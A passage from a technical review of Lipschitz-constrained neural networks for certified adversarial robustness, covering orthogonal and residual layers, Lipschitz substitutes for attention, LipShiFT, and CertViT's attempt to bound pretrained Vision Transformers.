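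At test time, CPL and SLL still require the second convolution. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) and BCOP, another orthogonal design, need no more computation than standard convolutions, because their weights can be computed in advance. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL in general, SOC when resources are plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when prediction speed is crucial. They also warn that CPL is sensitive to its initial weights, after numerical errors spoiled the training of a small network on CIFAR-100.

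Once the bounds are tight, the choice of layer seems to matter less than the training data. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) added eight fully connected layers to LiResNet and compared seven ways of controlling their Lipschitz constants. CRA on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 75.4% with AOL to 78.1% with either a matrix exponential or the paper's own orthogonalized version of (I + W)x. SLL reached 75.6%. All these networks trained on both real and generated images. With real images alone, the best design fell from 78.1% to 69.2%, a loss over three times as large as the gap between the best and worst layers.

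### What nonexpansive networks can express

A nonexpansive network can't approximate x² over a wide range, but that restriction is intended. Constraining every layer may also exclude some 1-Lipschitz functions, which is a more serious objection.

For ordinary feed-forward ReLU networks, the objection is correct. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, the network can't even compute |x|. The usual formula,

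|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

uses the weights (1, −1) before the ReLUs and (1, 1) after them. Both have norm √2, and dividing each by √2 leaves only |x|/2.

More layers can't produce |x| exactly either. Its slope is -1 below zero and 1 above it, so no layer can shorten a change in x on either side. An inactive ReLU removes any part of the change that reaches it, so every ReLU that receives part of the change must be active on both sides. That would make the network linear, but |x| is not linear. Prach and colleagues credit Anil and co-authors with showing that ReLU limits 1-Lipschitz networks in this way.

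Anil and co-authors' remedy is GroupSort, which sorts numbers within groups and is called MaxMin when the groups have two numbers. Sorting only reorders its inputs, so a small change in the input produces a change of the same length in the output. To compute |x|, a network can turn x into (x, −x)/√2, sort the pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and combine the two numbers with weights (1, −1)/√2. Both sets of weights have norm 1. Murari and colleagues report that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function.

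A residual block can do the same sorting with ReLU, because the skip connection keeps the information that ReLU alone would lose. If W is the single row (−1, 1)/√2 and b is zero, the convex potential layer sends (x₁, x₂) to (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)), so (2, 5) becomes (5, 2).

In 2025, Murari and colleagues used this to prove that 1-Lipschitz ResNets built from such blocks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function to any accuracy on a compact (closed and bounded) set, such as the set of valid images. One version of their proof starts from 1-Lipschitz functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well. Each is a maximum of minimums of linear functions (plus constants) with slopes of at most 1. The first layer computes all the linear functions, and the residual blocks then take the maximums and minimums two numbers at a time.

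This theorem doesn't quite cover the networks that people train, in which the first layer also has norm 1. The theorem requires only the complete function to be 1-Lipschitz, so the first layer can have a larger norm. For example, two linear functions with the same slope of length 1 give that layer a norm of √2, and the product bound is then at least √2. Murari and colleagues say that their theory doesn't settle what happens when the first layer has norm 1.

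The second theorem removes this problem with a different design. For inputs with d coordinates, a sufficiently deep network of width d + 3 is enough. It carries a copy of the input and three other numbers, which it uses to compute one linear function at a time and update a running maximum. Explicit limits on the weights ensure that none of these four parts changes by more than the input does. The output combines them with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz even though some of its layers are not.

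The corresponding result for several outputs is still unproved. Murari and colleagues show that their networks can approximate any vector-valued 1-Lipschitz function, but those networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. Approximating each output separately doesn't solve the problem, because ten scores that are each 1-Lipschitz can form a vector with a Lipschitz constant of up to √10.

For classification, however, separate scores would be enough in principle. Each class's score can be the distance to the edge of its region, positive inside and negative outside, which is a 1-Lipschitz function. At a point whose distance to the decision boundary is r, the correct class has score r and the nearest other class has score −r, so the margin is 2r. The difference between two 1-Lipschitz scores changes at most twice as fast as the input, so the certified radius is 2r/2 = r, the largest possible. The scalar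 theorems show that each score can be approximated, so the open question about vectors does not limit what a classifier can certify.

These theorems don't establish how large a network must be or whether training will find the right weights, and practical networks seem to lack capacity. In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues note that LiResNet gains little beyond about a dozen blocks, although it still can't fully fit the CIFAR-10 training set. Adding eight fully connected layers raised its CRA from 70.0% to 73.4%, with generated images in the training data in both cases. An ordinary network with that many extra weights would risk overfitting.

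### Where strict contraction is needed

Strict contraction matters when a system applies a network repeatedly, as the audio-circuit models do. If the map is only nonexpansive, its outputs may never settle. For example, −x sends 3 to −3 and back forever. A contraction with constant 0.9 reduces the distance to its single fixed point by at least a tenth each time, so after 50 applications less than 1% of the initial distance remains.

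Image restoration is another such case. To sharpen a blurred photograph, a plug-and-play method alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the current image so that blurring it would better reproduce the photograph, and the second passes it through a denoising network. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, build a 30-layer denoiser for this purpose. Each layer first mixes the current image x with the noisy image y,

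(1 − α)x + αy, with α between 0 and 1,

which shrinks differences in x by the factor 1 − α. It then reduces fine detail by shrinking high-frequency coefficients towards zero, which can't increase distances. A convolution follows, with a norm just below 1/(1 − α), so it uses up nearly all the room that the mixing step created, and the layer remains a contraction.

On a standard set of colour photographs with mild noise, the contractive denoiser reached a signal-to-noise score of 32.74 dB. The best earlier network with a proven bound reached 30.12 dB, and Restormer, an unconstrained transformer, reached 33.85 dB. The 1.1 dB gap to Restormer means roughly 29% more squared error. When Shukla and Nair used the denoisers repeatedly to double the resolution of blurred images, the contractive network did better than Restormer, scoring 25.61 dB to 24.51 dB, and some unconstrained denoisers diverged.

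The proof does not establish robustness to perturbations of the noisy image, because it treats each layer as a function of x with y fixed, and such a perturbation changes y in every layer. With α = 0.5, the same inequalities allow the difference between outputs to grow in each layer by almost the size of the change in y, or by about 30 times that size over the whole network. Shukla and Nair's claim that the output never changes by more than the input therefore needs a further argument.

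Neural ODEs can be contractive too. They replace the stack of blocks with a continuous flow, in which a network F gives the velocity dx/dt = F(x). Meunier and colleagues prove that if the symmetric part of F's Jacobian J, which is (J + Jᵀ)/2, has no eigenvalue above λ, distances after time t are at most e^(λt) times their initial size. With λ = −1, distances shrink to 37% or less of their initial size by time 1. A regularization term can push λ below zero during training, but if the term is computed only at sampled points, the flow isn't guaranteed to contract elsewhere.

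Subtracting cx from the velocity lowers every eigenvalue by c, so it gives a guarantee if some λ is already known. But it shrinks all differences alike, including those between classes. Computing the flow also requires finite steps, which can undo the contraction. The flow dx/dt = −3x pulls all points together, but a single residual step of length 1 turns x into −2x and doubles every distance.

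## What can replace dot-product attention?

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant because tokens with larger norms produce larger scores, and the resulting weights then multiply those same tokens. A substitute has to break this link. The smallest change is to keep the inner products but divide every score by a single number that depends on the tokens. *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a well-chosen divisor makes attention Lipschitz.

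For the tokens 0 and t, standard attention with a = 1 has a derivative of 1/2 + t²/4 with respect to the first token. Dividing the scores by the largest squared token length, here t², reduces the t²/4 term to 1/4, so the derivative is 1/2 + 1/4 for every t. But the scores then lie between −1 and 1, so no token among 196 can receive more than about 3.7% of the weight. The same paper describes the purpose of attention as selecting a small number of inputs, which this divisor almost prevents. Multiplying the normalized scores by a constant s would sharpen the selection but raise the derivative to 1/2 + s/4.

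### Scoring tokens by distance

Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which gives a pair of tokens a high score when they are close together:

s_ij = −‖W_Q x_i − W_K x_j‖² / √k.

A softmax turns the scores into weights as usual. The layer is Lipschitz if the queries and keys use the same matrix (W_K = W_Q).

With single-number tokens and weights of 1, the derivative of output i with respect to its own token is

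P_ii + 2 Var_i,

where Var_i is again the variance of the tokens under the weights for token i. Dot-product attention has a similar variance term, which grows without limit as the tokens move apart. In L2 attention the weights prevent this. Each token's distance to itself is zero, which is the highest possible score, so a token at distance d has at most e^(−d²) times that weight. Its contribution to the variance is at most d²e^(−d²), which goes to zero as d grows. For the tokens 0 and t, the derivative never exceeds about 1.3, whereas dot-product attention reaches 25.5 at t = 10.

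The number of tokens still matters, because many distant tokens can together outweigh a near one. If d_j is the distance from token i to token j, then

Var_i ≤ Σ d_j² e^(−d_j²) / Σ e^(−d_j²).

The right-hand side is largest when all the other tokens are equally far away, and its maximum m solves

m e^(m+1) = n − 1.

The value of m is 0.28 for 2 tokens, 3.1 for 196, and 4.2 for 784, so it grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of n.

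The same number appears in Kim and colleagues' bound for a layer with several heads:

(√n / √k) (4m + 1) √(Σ_h ‖W_Q,h‖² ‖W_V,h‖²) ‖W_O‖.

Here h runs over the heads, and W_O is the matrix that combines their outputs. The bound does not depend on the norms of the tokens. The factor √n is there because Euclidean distance adds up the squared changes of all n outputs, and the bound allows every output to change by its maximum at once. Kim and colleagues also bound the largest change in any single coordinate, and that bound grows only like log n.

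With 196 tokens, 12 heads, k = 64 and all matrix norms equal to 1, the Euclidean bound is about 82. Halving the side of each patch gives 784 tokens and a bound of about 217. To make the attention branch nonexpansive using the 196-token bound, a designer would have to divide its output by at least 82. Without that division, the attention halves of 12 blocks alone have a product bound of 83¹², or about 10²³. This is far below the 10¹²³ for a standard Vision Transformer, but still too large to be useful for certification.

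L2 attention also depends on using the same matrix for queries and keys. If the matrices differ, a token's query can be far from its own key, so the token may not give itself a high score. Suppose the keys are twice the queries and the tokens are 10 and 0. The first query, 10, is equally far from the keys 20 and 0, so both tokens get half the weight. The derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is −99.5, and its size grows with the square of the distance between the tokens.

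Kim and colleagues also apply an extra factor of W_QᵀW_Q/√k to the tokens before the value matrix. If W_Q maps some direction to zero, two tokens can be arbitrarily far apart along it and still be scored as close. The factor removes that direction's contribution to the output too.

### LipsFormer

*LipsFormer* (2023) replaces or reweights most of the parts that make a transformer's Lipschitz constant large or infinite. Each step in one of its blocks computes

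CenterNorm(x + DropPath(α f(x))).

The branch f is attention, a convolution, or a small network applied to each token. The number α scales down the branch's output, and DropPath skips the branch at random during training.

Scaled cosine attention scores a query and a key by the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by a scale τ, so the scores stay between −τ and τ however long the tokens are. But the cosine is discontinuous at zero. For example, the queries 0.001 and −0.001 have cosines of 1 and −1 with the key 1, and these cosines stay the same as both queries approach zero. A Lipschitz version therefore has to smooth the normalization, for example by dividing a vector q by √(‖q‖² + ε), which gives a map with Lipschitz constant 1/√ε. The values also need a length limit, because a small shift in weight between two values that are far apart could otherwise move the output by any amount.

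If a head treats its queries, keys and values all in this way and its weight matrices have norm 1, adding up the three effects gives the bound

(τ + (1 + 2τ)√n) / √ε.

The bound no longer depends on the length of the tokens, but it again includes the factor 1/√ε from layer normalization. With τ = 10, 196 tokens and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 300,000.

CenterNorm takes the place of layer normalization. It subtracts a token's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation:

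γ ⊙ (x − μ) + β.

Subtracting the mean never makes a difference between tokens longer, so CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest absolute entry of γ. The tokens (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.001, −0.001, 0.001, −0.001), which layer normalization moved about 707 times further apart, keep their distance when γ = 1. But CenterNorm doesn't limit the length of tokens, so dot-product attention after it would still have no global Lipschitz constant. The two replacements therefore have to be used together.

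The weight α can keep the product bound from growing with depth. But with 24 branches that each have a constant of 300,000, α must be at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to keep the product below e. An α that small would leave attention with almost no influence on the output.

These changes were meant to stabilize training, which doesn't require a small proven Lipschitz constant. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) point out in *LIPSHIFT* that the LipsFormer paper reports ImageNet results but no Lipschitz constant for the whole model and no robust accuracy.

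### Attention as a gradient step

The convex potential layer is nonexpansive because it moves its input a short step downhill on a convex function. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build an attention layer on the same principle. For a query token x and context tokens y₁, …, yₙ, the layer computes

x − η Σ P_j A y_j, with P_j proportional to exp(xᵀA y_j).

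This differs from a standard attention block in two ways. The layer subtracts the weighted average instead of adding it, and the same matrix A determines both the scores and the values. The average is then the gradient, with respect to x, of

log( (1/n) Σ exp(xᵀA y_j) ),

which is convex. The second derivative of this function is the covariance of the vectors A y_j under the attention weights. If none of these vectors is longer than B, the covariance has no eigenvalue above B², and the layer is nonexpansive in x for any η between 0 and 2/B². With context tokens 0 and 10 and A = 1, the largest allowed step is 0.02. The derivative at x = 0 is then 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5.

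This guarantee assumes that the context stays fixed. In an image classifier, the same tokens serve as queries and as context, so a change to the image changes both. Let A = −1, let every token be a number between −1 and 1, and take the largest allowed step, η = 2. If all tokens equal x, their weighted average is also x, and the layer sends each token to x + 2x = 3x. An image whose tokens are all 0.1 and another whose tokens are all 0.2 therefore end up three times as far apart, even though the layer is nonexpansive when only the query changes. Furuya and colleagues prove that the layer is also Lipschitz in the context, but the constant depends on the set that contains the tokens and, for a whole network, on the depth.

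B exists only if that set is compact. Each layer needs its own B, based on where the previous layers can send the tokens. In the example with A = −1, the possible range grows from 1 to 3, so the step in the next such layer can be only one ninth as long. Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that these sets are difficult to estimate precisely and that the resulting bound may be hard to certify in practice.

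Their main theorem states that networks of gradient-step attention and convex potential layers can approximate any score that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C. On a compact set, some such network approximates the score as closely as desired and obeys the same two limits. The distance between two contexts is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that tokens must travel to turn one context into the other. Because this distance is an average over tokens, the result holds for any number of them. If a perturbation moves n tokens by a total Euclidean distance d, the average movement is at most d/√n, so a score with C = √n and a fixed query is 1-Lipschitz in the ordinary sense.

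The proof extends Murari and colleagues' proof for ResNets. It shows that the maximum or minimum of two such networks is again such a network, and that some network can match any two target values that the limits allow. A version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem then gives the approximation. Taking the maximum of two networks requires running them side by side, which for attention takes two successive layers.

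As in the ResNet theorem, the limits apply only to the complete function, so the product bound may still be large. The result also covers only one score at a time. This theorem shows that the limits don't prevent a transformer of this kind from representing a robust classifier, but it doesn't show that anyone could train or certify one.

Furuya and colleagues also cite an anonymous 2026 conference submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, which starts from a similar convex function but uses proximal steps. A proximal step follows the slope at the point where the step ends. For the flow dx/dt = −3x, a proximal step of length 1 sends x to x/4, while an ordinary gradient step of the same length sends it to −2x. Proximal steps of any length on a convex function are nonexpansive, so they don't require a limit on token size.

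### Fixed mixing in place of attention

Attention passes information between patches in a transformer, but a layer can also do this with weights that are the same for every image. Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches in an appendix to their 2023 LiResNet paper. They removed layer normalization from a transformer and replaced its attention with either OLSA, a 1-Lipschitz form of self-attention by Xu and co-authors, or a spatial MLP, which mixes patches using fixed learned weights. All the networks have 12 blocks and a width of 256, and the radius is 36/255.

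| Mixing between patches | Branch within each patch | CRA on CIFAR-10 | CRA on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA | conventional | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Spatial MLP | conventional | 62.6% | 33.7% |
| Spatial MLP | linear | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| Convolutions (LiResNet) | linear | 66.3% | 37.8% |

The appendix lists 66.9% and 38.3% for LiResNet, but the rest of the paper gives these results for a network twice as wide. At equal width, the best transformer variant is behind LiResNet by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100.

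The two networks with conventional branches give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how they mix patches. The one with fixed weights scores 6.0 points higher than the one with OLSA on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 points higher on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues conjecture that Lipschitz attention does badly mainly because its bounds are loose, whereas the norm of a fixed linear map can be computed almost exactly. The result fits this explanation, but OLSA could instead simply be a less useful way to mix patches. They also say that none of the Lipschitz attention modules they tried was competitive, but their table has no result for L2 attention.

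Menon and colleagues' LipShiFT network goes further and mixes patches without any learned weights. Following the earlier ShiftViT network, it moves some of the channels at each patch to neighbouring patches. A shift only relocates numbers, so it is nonexpansive whatever the number or length of the tokens. Each shift moves information by one patch, so information spreads further with more layers.

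Most of the other parts come from LiResNet and LipsFormer. LipShiFT uses CenterNorm, linear residual convolutions, MaxMin and the EMMA loss. Menon and colleagues trained it with 49 million parameters, the size of the large LiResNet. At 36/255 and without generated training images, the two networks compare as follows:

| Dataset | LipShiFT, ordinary accuracy | LipShiFT, CRA | LiResNet, ordinary accuracy | LiResNet, CRA |
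|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 34.1% | 55.2% | 38.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36.2% | 28.1% | 44.6% | 30.6% |

LipShiFT is 2.5 to 4.2 points behind in CRA and 8 to 12 points behind in ordinary accuracy. With generated images, its CRA rises to 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.1% and 41.5% for LiResNet. Without generated images, its reported Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 is 192, so certifying a radius of 36/255 by the basic formula takes a margin of about 38.

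LipShiFT's certified figures may be too high because Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by 1 − p at test time, where p is the dropout rate. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, but in PyTorch, which they used, a dropout layer does nothing at test time, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying by 1 − p therefore gives a number below the proven bound. With p = 0.6, this multiplication would enlarge every certified radius by a factor of 2.5.

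Menon and colleagues' own test of different dropout rates adds to the doubt. The network with p = 0.6 had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to the scaling. An ensemble of attacks at the same radius left 65.0% of the CIFAR-10 predictions correct, slightly more than the 63.2% that count as certified. This is consistent with the certified figure but doesn't confirm it, because a stronger attack might succeed where these failed.

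### Is a network without attention still a transformer?

LipShiFT has the general layout of a transformer. It divides the image into patches and alternates between mixing patches and processing each one separately. The LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues cites MetaFormer, a 2022 analysis of this layout, as a sign that certified networks can benefit from transformer-era design without using attention. Like LipShiFT, LipNeXt mixes patches by shifting channels.

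LipShiFT should not count as a transformer when the question is whether attention can be certified. Attention computes its mixing weights from the content of the image, which makes its Lipschitz constant hard to control, whereas a shift is the same for every image. Shifting channels and then applying a linear map at each patch is a convolution whose kernel uses only one position per channel. The success of such a network is evidence that attention can be replaced, but it does not show that attention can be certified.

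In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues write that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Read literally, the claim about radii is too strong, because the OLSA network has a CRA of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 36/255, close to the 58.3% of BCOP, an early convolutional design.

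At the same radius and width, OLSA's accuracy is nearly 10 points below LiResNet's. Menon and colleagues also list CertViT, a pretrained transformer with L2 attention, at 33.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. Neither comparison includes a radius above 36/255, although convolutional networks have published results at larger radii.

Other recent work on certifying attention doesn't close this gap. Ataei's certificates cover single heads of a language model, not an image classifier. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) certifies image classifiers with PixelDP, but the guarantee comes from random noise, as in randomized smoothing. PixelDP adds noise inside the network and needs a limit on how far an input change can move the representation at that point. A patch embedding has such a limit because it is linear, and noise added after it behaved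 as the theory predicts. When the noise was added after an attention block, the network learned to absorb it, so accuracy stayed the same at every noise level, and the method certified nothing.

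## Can a pretrained model be given a small Lipschitz bound?

Redesigned residual blocks and attention substitutes usually require training a new network from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for a large Vision Transformer. Lowering the Lipschitz bound of a pretrained model would avoid this. *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) starts from pretrained weights for this reason, and describes earlier Lipschitz methods as computationally prohibitive for transformers, which have 5 to 660 million parameters.

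Shrinking the weights lowers the bound, but it usually lowers the margin too. For example, halving every weight in a network of ten bias-free linear layers with ReLUs between them divides both the product bound and every margin by 1,024.

Halving the weights has a different effect in a residual network because it leaves the skip connection unchanged. Suppose each branch has two linear layers, no biases and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Halving both layers lowers the branch's constant to 0.25, so the product bound for 16 blocks falls from 65,536 to about 36. But each branch then contributes a quarter of what it did in training, so the network computes a different function and may no longer classify well.

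### Dividing and clipping singular values

Two simple methods reduce a trained matrix's spectral norm to 1. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm shrinks all singular values by the same factor. Clipping replaces every singular value above 1 with 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and its two outputs are the class scores. The input (0.1, 0.5) gets scores of 1 and 0.5, so the first class wins by a margin of 0.5. With L = 10, the certified radius is 0.035. Dividing the whole layer by 10 gives scores of 0.1 and 0.05, which leaves the prediction and the radius unchanged. Clipping only the gain of 10 down to 1 gives scores of 0.1 and 0.5, so the prediction changes to the second class.

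Clipping helps when the directions with large gains contribute little to the margin, because it then lowers the bound with little loss of margin. But pretrained layers are adjusted to each other. If one layer multiplies a direction by 10 and the next multiplies it by 0.1, their combined gain is 1. Clipping the first layer's gain to 1 reduces the combined gain to 0.1.

If the computed singular values are accurate, both methods guarantee that each matrix has a norm of 1, but they don't guarantee anything about the model's accuracy or margins. In a residual network, each residual branch can still have a Lipschitz constant of up to 1, so with the skip connection the bound per block can still be 2.

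A convolution's singular values can be computed and easily clipped one spatial frequency at a time, but Brau and colleagues point out that this generally produces kernels as large as the image. Cutting such a kernel back to 3 × 3 changes its singular values again, so the guarantee is lost unless someone recomputes the norm.

### Fine-tuning with a penalty

Fine-tuning can lower the bound while letting the weights adapt. The usual method adds a penalty to the loss for large spectral norms. Parseval networks (Cisse et al.) penalize the distance between WᵀW and the identity, which pulls all singular values towards 1.

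A penalty encourages small norms but doesn't guarantee them, because training must also reduce the classification loss. Suppose the classification loss for a single weight w is (w − 3)² and the penalty is 9(w − 1)². The sum is smallest at w = 1.2, and 32 such layers have a product bound of 1.2³², or about 342. The only guaranteed bound is the one computed from the norms after training, which is valid whatever its size.

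Fine-tuning can also enforce the limit, either by projecting the weights after every update, as in the method of Gouk and colleagues, or by always using W/‖W‖ in place of W in the layer. Both approaches keep the norm at or below the chosen value throughout. Accuracy remains uncertain, because training has to recover from the initial division or clipping.

Some penalties measure stretching at sampled points instead of computing norms. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to training images and penalizes the network whenever its features move more than a chosen constant allows. With a classifier that compares features to stored prototypes, this method kept 52.9% accuracy on handwritten digits under an attack that nearly defeated the unconstrained networks. The paper describes this robustness as empirical, since sampling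 cannot rule out larger stretching at other points.

Random noise is also a poor way to find the worst direction. For example, a linear map on 3,072 pixel values that multiplies one direction by 100 and all orthogonal directions by 0.1 has a Lipschitz constant of 100, but it enlarges a typical random perturbation by a factor of only about 1.8.

### Limiting only the change

A popular way to fine-tune large models leaves the pretrained matrix W₀ frozen and adds a trainable product BA of two thin matrices. This is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A penalty on BA keeps the new network close to the old one, but it says little about the Lipschitz constant, because

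‖W₀‖ − ‖BA‖ ≤ ‖W₀ + BA‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + ‖BA‖.

If W₀ has norm 10 and the update has norm 0.5, the new norm is between 9.5 and 10.5. Reducing it to 1 would take an update of norm at least 9, and the penalty discourages updates that large.

The low rank is a second obstacle. An update of rank r must map some nonzero combination of the r + 1 most stretched directions of W₀ to zero. W₀ still stretches that combination by at least its (r + 1)th singular value, so the updated matrix's norm can't be smaller than that value. For example, if W₀ is a large matrix that multiplies every vector by 10, no rank-2 update can lower its norm.

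*Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (Yin, Yang and Wang, 2025) adapts the activation functions instead. The method replaces each one with a ratio of polynomials and makes low-rank changes to the coefficients. On a small pretrained Vision Transformer, training 0.4% of the parameters gave 90.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 90.71% for full fine-tuning. The paper claims "bounded functional deviation", but this limits only the distance from the pretrained model, so if that model is fragile, the adapted one can be just as fragile.

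### How CertViT works

CertViT is the most direct attempt to lower the bound of a pretrained transformer. It first replaces dot-product attention with the L2 attention of Kim and colleagues, using the same matrix for queries and keys. For the ImageNet models, Gupta and Verma froze the other layers of the encoder and trained the new attention for 40 to 70 epochs. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points.

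The method then treats each layer separately. It runs training images through the network and records the layer's inputs x and outputs y. It looks for a matrix W with small entries that still roughly reproduces these outputs, using the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which alternates between two steps.

The proximal step shrinks the weights by subtracting a constant β from the size of every entry and setting entries no larger than β to zero. When β is 0.1, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.05 becomes 0. This reduces the sum of the absolute values of the entries. That sum is never smaller than the spectral norm, but a matrix with a smaller sum can have a larger norm. The 3 × 3 identity matrix has a sum of 3 and a norm of 1, while a matrix whose only nonzero entry is 2 has a sum of 2 and a norm of 2.

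The projection step pulls the weights back towards matrices that reproduce the recorded outputs. In a ReLU layer, any difference between Wx and the recorded output y counts as error where y is positive. Where y is zero, only positive values of Wx count, since ReLU sets negative values to zero. The average squared error in each batch must stay below a tolerance η.

This formulation covers activation functions that are proximity operators of convex functions, and such operators are always nonexpansive. ReLU is one, but GELU, the smooth activation in most Vision Transformers, has a slope above 1 in places, so it isn't. The convergence theorem that Gupta and Verma cite therefore doesn't cover layers that use GELU.

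After processing all the layers in parallel, CertViT fine-tunes the whole network to recover accuracy. The published algorithm doesn't limit the norms during fine-tuning, and no earlier step sets a target for them. CertViT therefore encourages a small bound but doesn't guarantee one in advance, and a certificate has to use the norms of the final weights.

### What CertViT achieved

Gupta and Verma tested small convolutional networks, small transformers they trained themselves, and 14 ImageNet transformers from the ViT, DeiT and Swin families. These are some of their transformer results at a radius of 36/255. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a harmful perturbation in small steps. They ran it on 1,000 images for ImageNet.

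| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy under attack, after | Certified accuracy | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small ViT | 81.4% | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100, small ViT | 55.3% | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, small ViT | 42.4% | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 13.2 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Tiny | 63.0% | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 10.9 |
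| ImageNet, DeiT-Tiny | 72.6% | 67.2% | 31.6% | 17.3% | 13.6 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base (16-pixel patches) | 78.8% | 73.2% | 59.3% | 0% | 1,720 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Large | 82.6% | 77.8% | 74.8% | 0% | 1.7 × 10⁹ |

Only the two smallest of the 14 ImageNet models, with about 5 million parameters each, have any certified accuracy. With a Lipschitz bound of 1,720, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 343. Gupta and Verma attribute the other 12 models' zero certified accuracy to a loose bound that grows with depth and size. Accuracy under attack rose slightly in most of the larger models, from 57.0% to 59.3% for ViT-Base, so the procedure may make them a little harder to attack even when their certified accuracy is zero.

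Constraining a pretrained model also doesn't always take less computation than the original training. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, constraining each transformer reportedly took about 8% more computation than training the original. The method did take less computation than the original training for most of the convolutional networks.

### Do the certified figures follow?

Kim and colleagues' bound for L2 attention could support a valid certificate. But Gupta and Verma give no formula for the attention bound they computed and don't explain how they included the skip connections. They state bounds only for the linear and convolutional layers and for GELU.

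They also don't mention layer normalization, and their numbers suggest that they left it out. Before the constraint, their bound for ViT-Tiny with L2 attention is 2 × 10²⁷. The network has 12 blocks with two branches each, so this is an average factor of about 14 per branch and its skip connection. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁶ and learned scales near 1, normalization alone has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. If the bound included normalization, the rest of each branch would need a constant of about 0.013 before any attempt to lower it, which is unlikely.

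Even without normalization, the final bound of 10.9 requires the attention layers to have small Lipschitz constants. If the 12 attention layers accounted for the whole bound, each could have a constant of only about 0.22. Kim and colleagues' formula gives about 41 per attention layer for this model when all matrix norms are 1, so the query, value and output matrices would each need a norm of about 0.18.

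The bound for GELU has a smaller error. Gupta and Verma read its largest slope off a graph as 1.12, but the maximum is about 1.129, at an input of √2. Over 12 blocks, this could make the total up to about 10% too low. They also estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which can lower the total further.

The certified figures for CertViT's transformers therefore don't follow from the bounds the paper states. The attack results are consistent with the figures, since accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy in every case, but surviving one attack is weaker evidence than a proof. The figures are best read as estimates until someone recomputes them with every layer included.

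### Adding parts to a frozen model

It may seem easier to leave the pretrained model alone and put a 1-Lipschitz classifier on top of its features. Let φ be the frozen backbone and h the classifier. Composition gives

‖h(φ(x)) − h(φ(x′))‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L_φ ‖x − x′‖.

The first inequality certifies a distance between features. Converting that into a distance between images requires the second inequality, which reintroduces the backbone's constant L_φ. A theorem by Khan and colleagues converts a radius of ε around the features into a radius of ε/L around the image, provided that L is valid in the region concerned. With a feature radius of 0.5 and a backbone bound of 1,000, the image radius is 0.0005, about an eighth of one step in one colour value.

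The classifier also can't give large margins to features that are close together. *CANDOR* (2026), a study of frozen encoders for medical images, derives the limit for features of length 1. If a classifier with Lipschitz constant L gives two features scores on opposite sides of its threshold, each at least m from the threshold, the features must be at least 2m/L apart. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier can't give both of them margins above 0.1.

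Adding a nonexpansive denoiser D in front of a pretrained network f leaves the Lipschitz bound unchanged, because the bound for f(D(x)) is the bound for f times 1. The true constant of f(D(x)) could be lower. For example, if f stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and D removes that direction, the combined network no longer stretches it. But proving a smaller constant requires analysing D and f together, because the product of their separate constants misses this effect.

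A good denoiser also has to leave clean images nearly unchanged, so the combined network still stretches the distance between two clean images about as much as f does. If the backbone has a bound of 1,000, the denoiser would need a constant of 0.001 to bring the combined bound down to 1, and a contraction that strong would erase the image.

Denoised smoothing avoids this limit because its guarantee comes from a vote over noisy copies of the input, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains. Denoisers sometimes change an image's class, so *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) improves these systems by fine-tuning the classifier on selected denoised images.

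### Distilling into a 1-Lipschitz student

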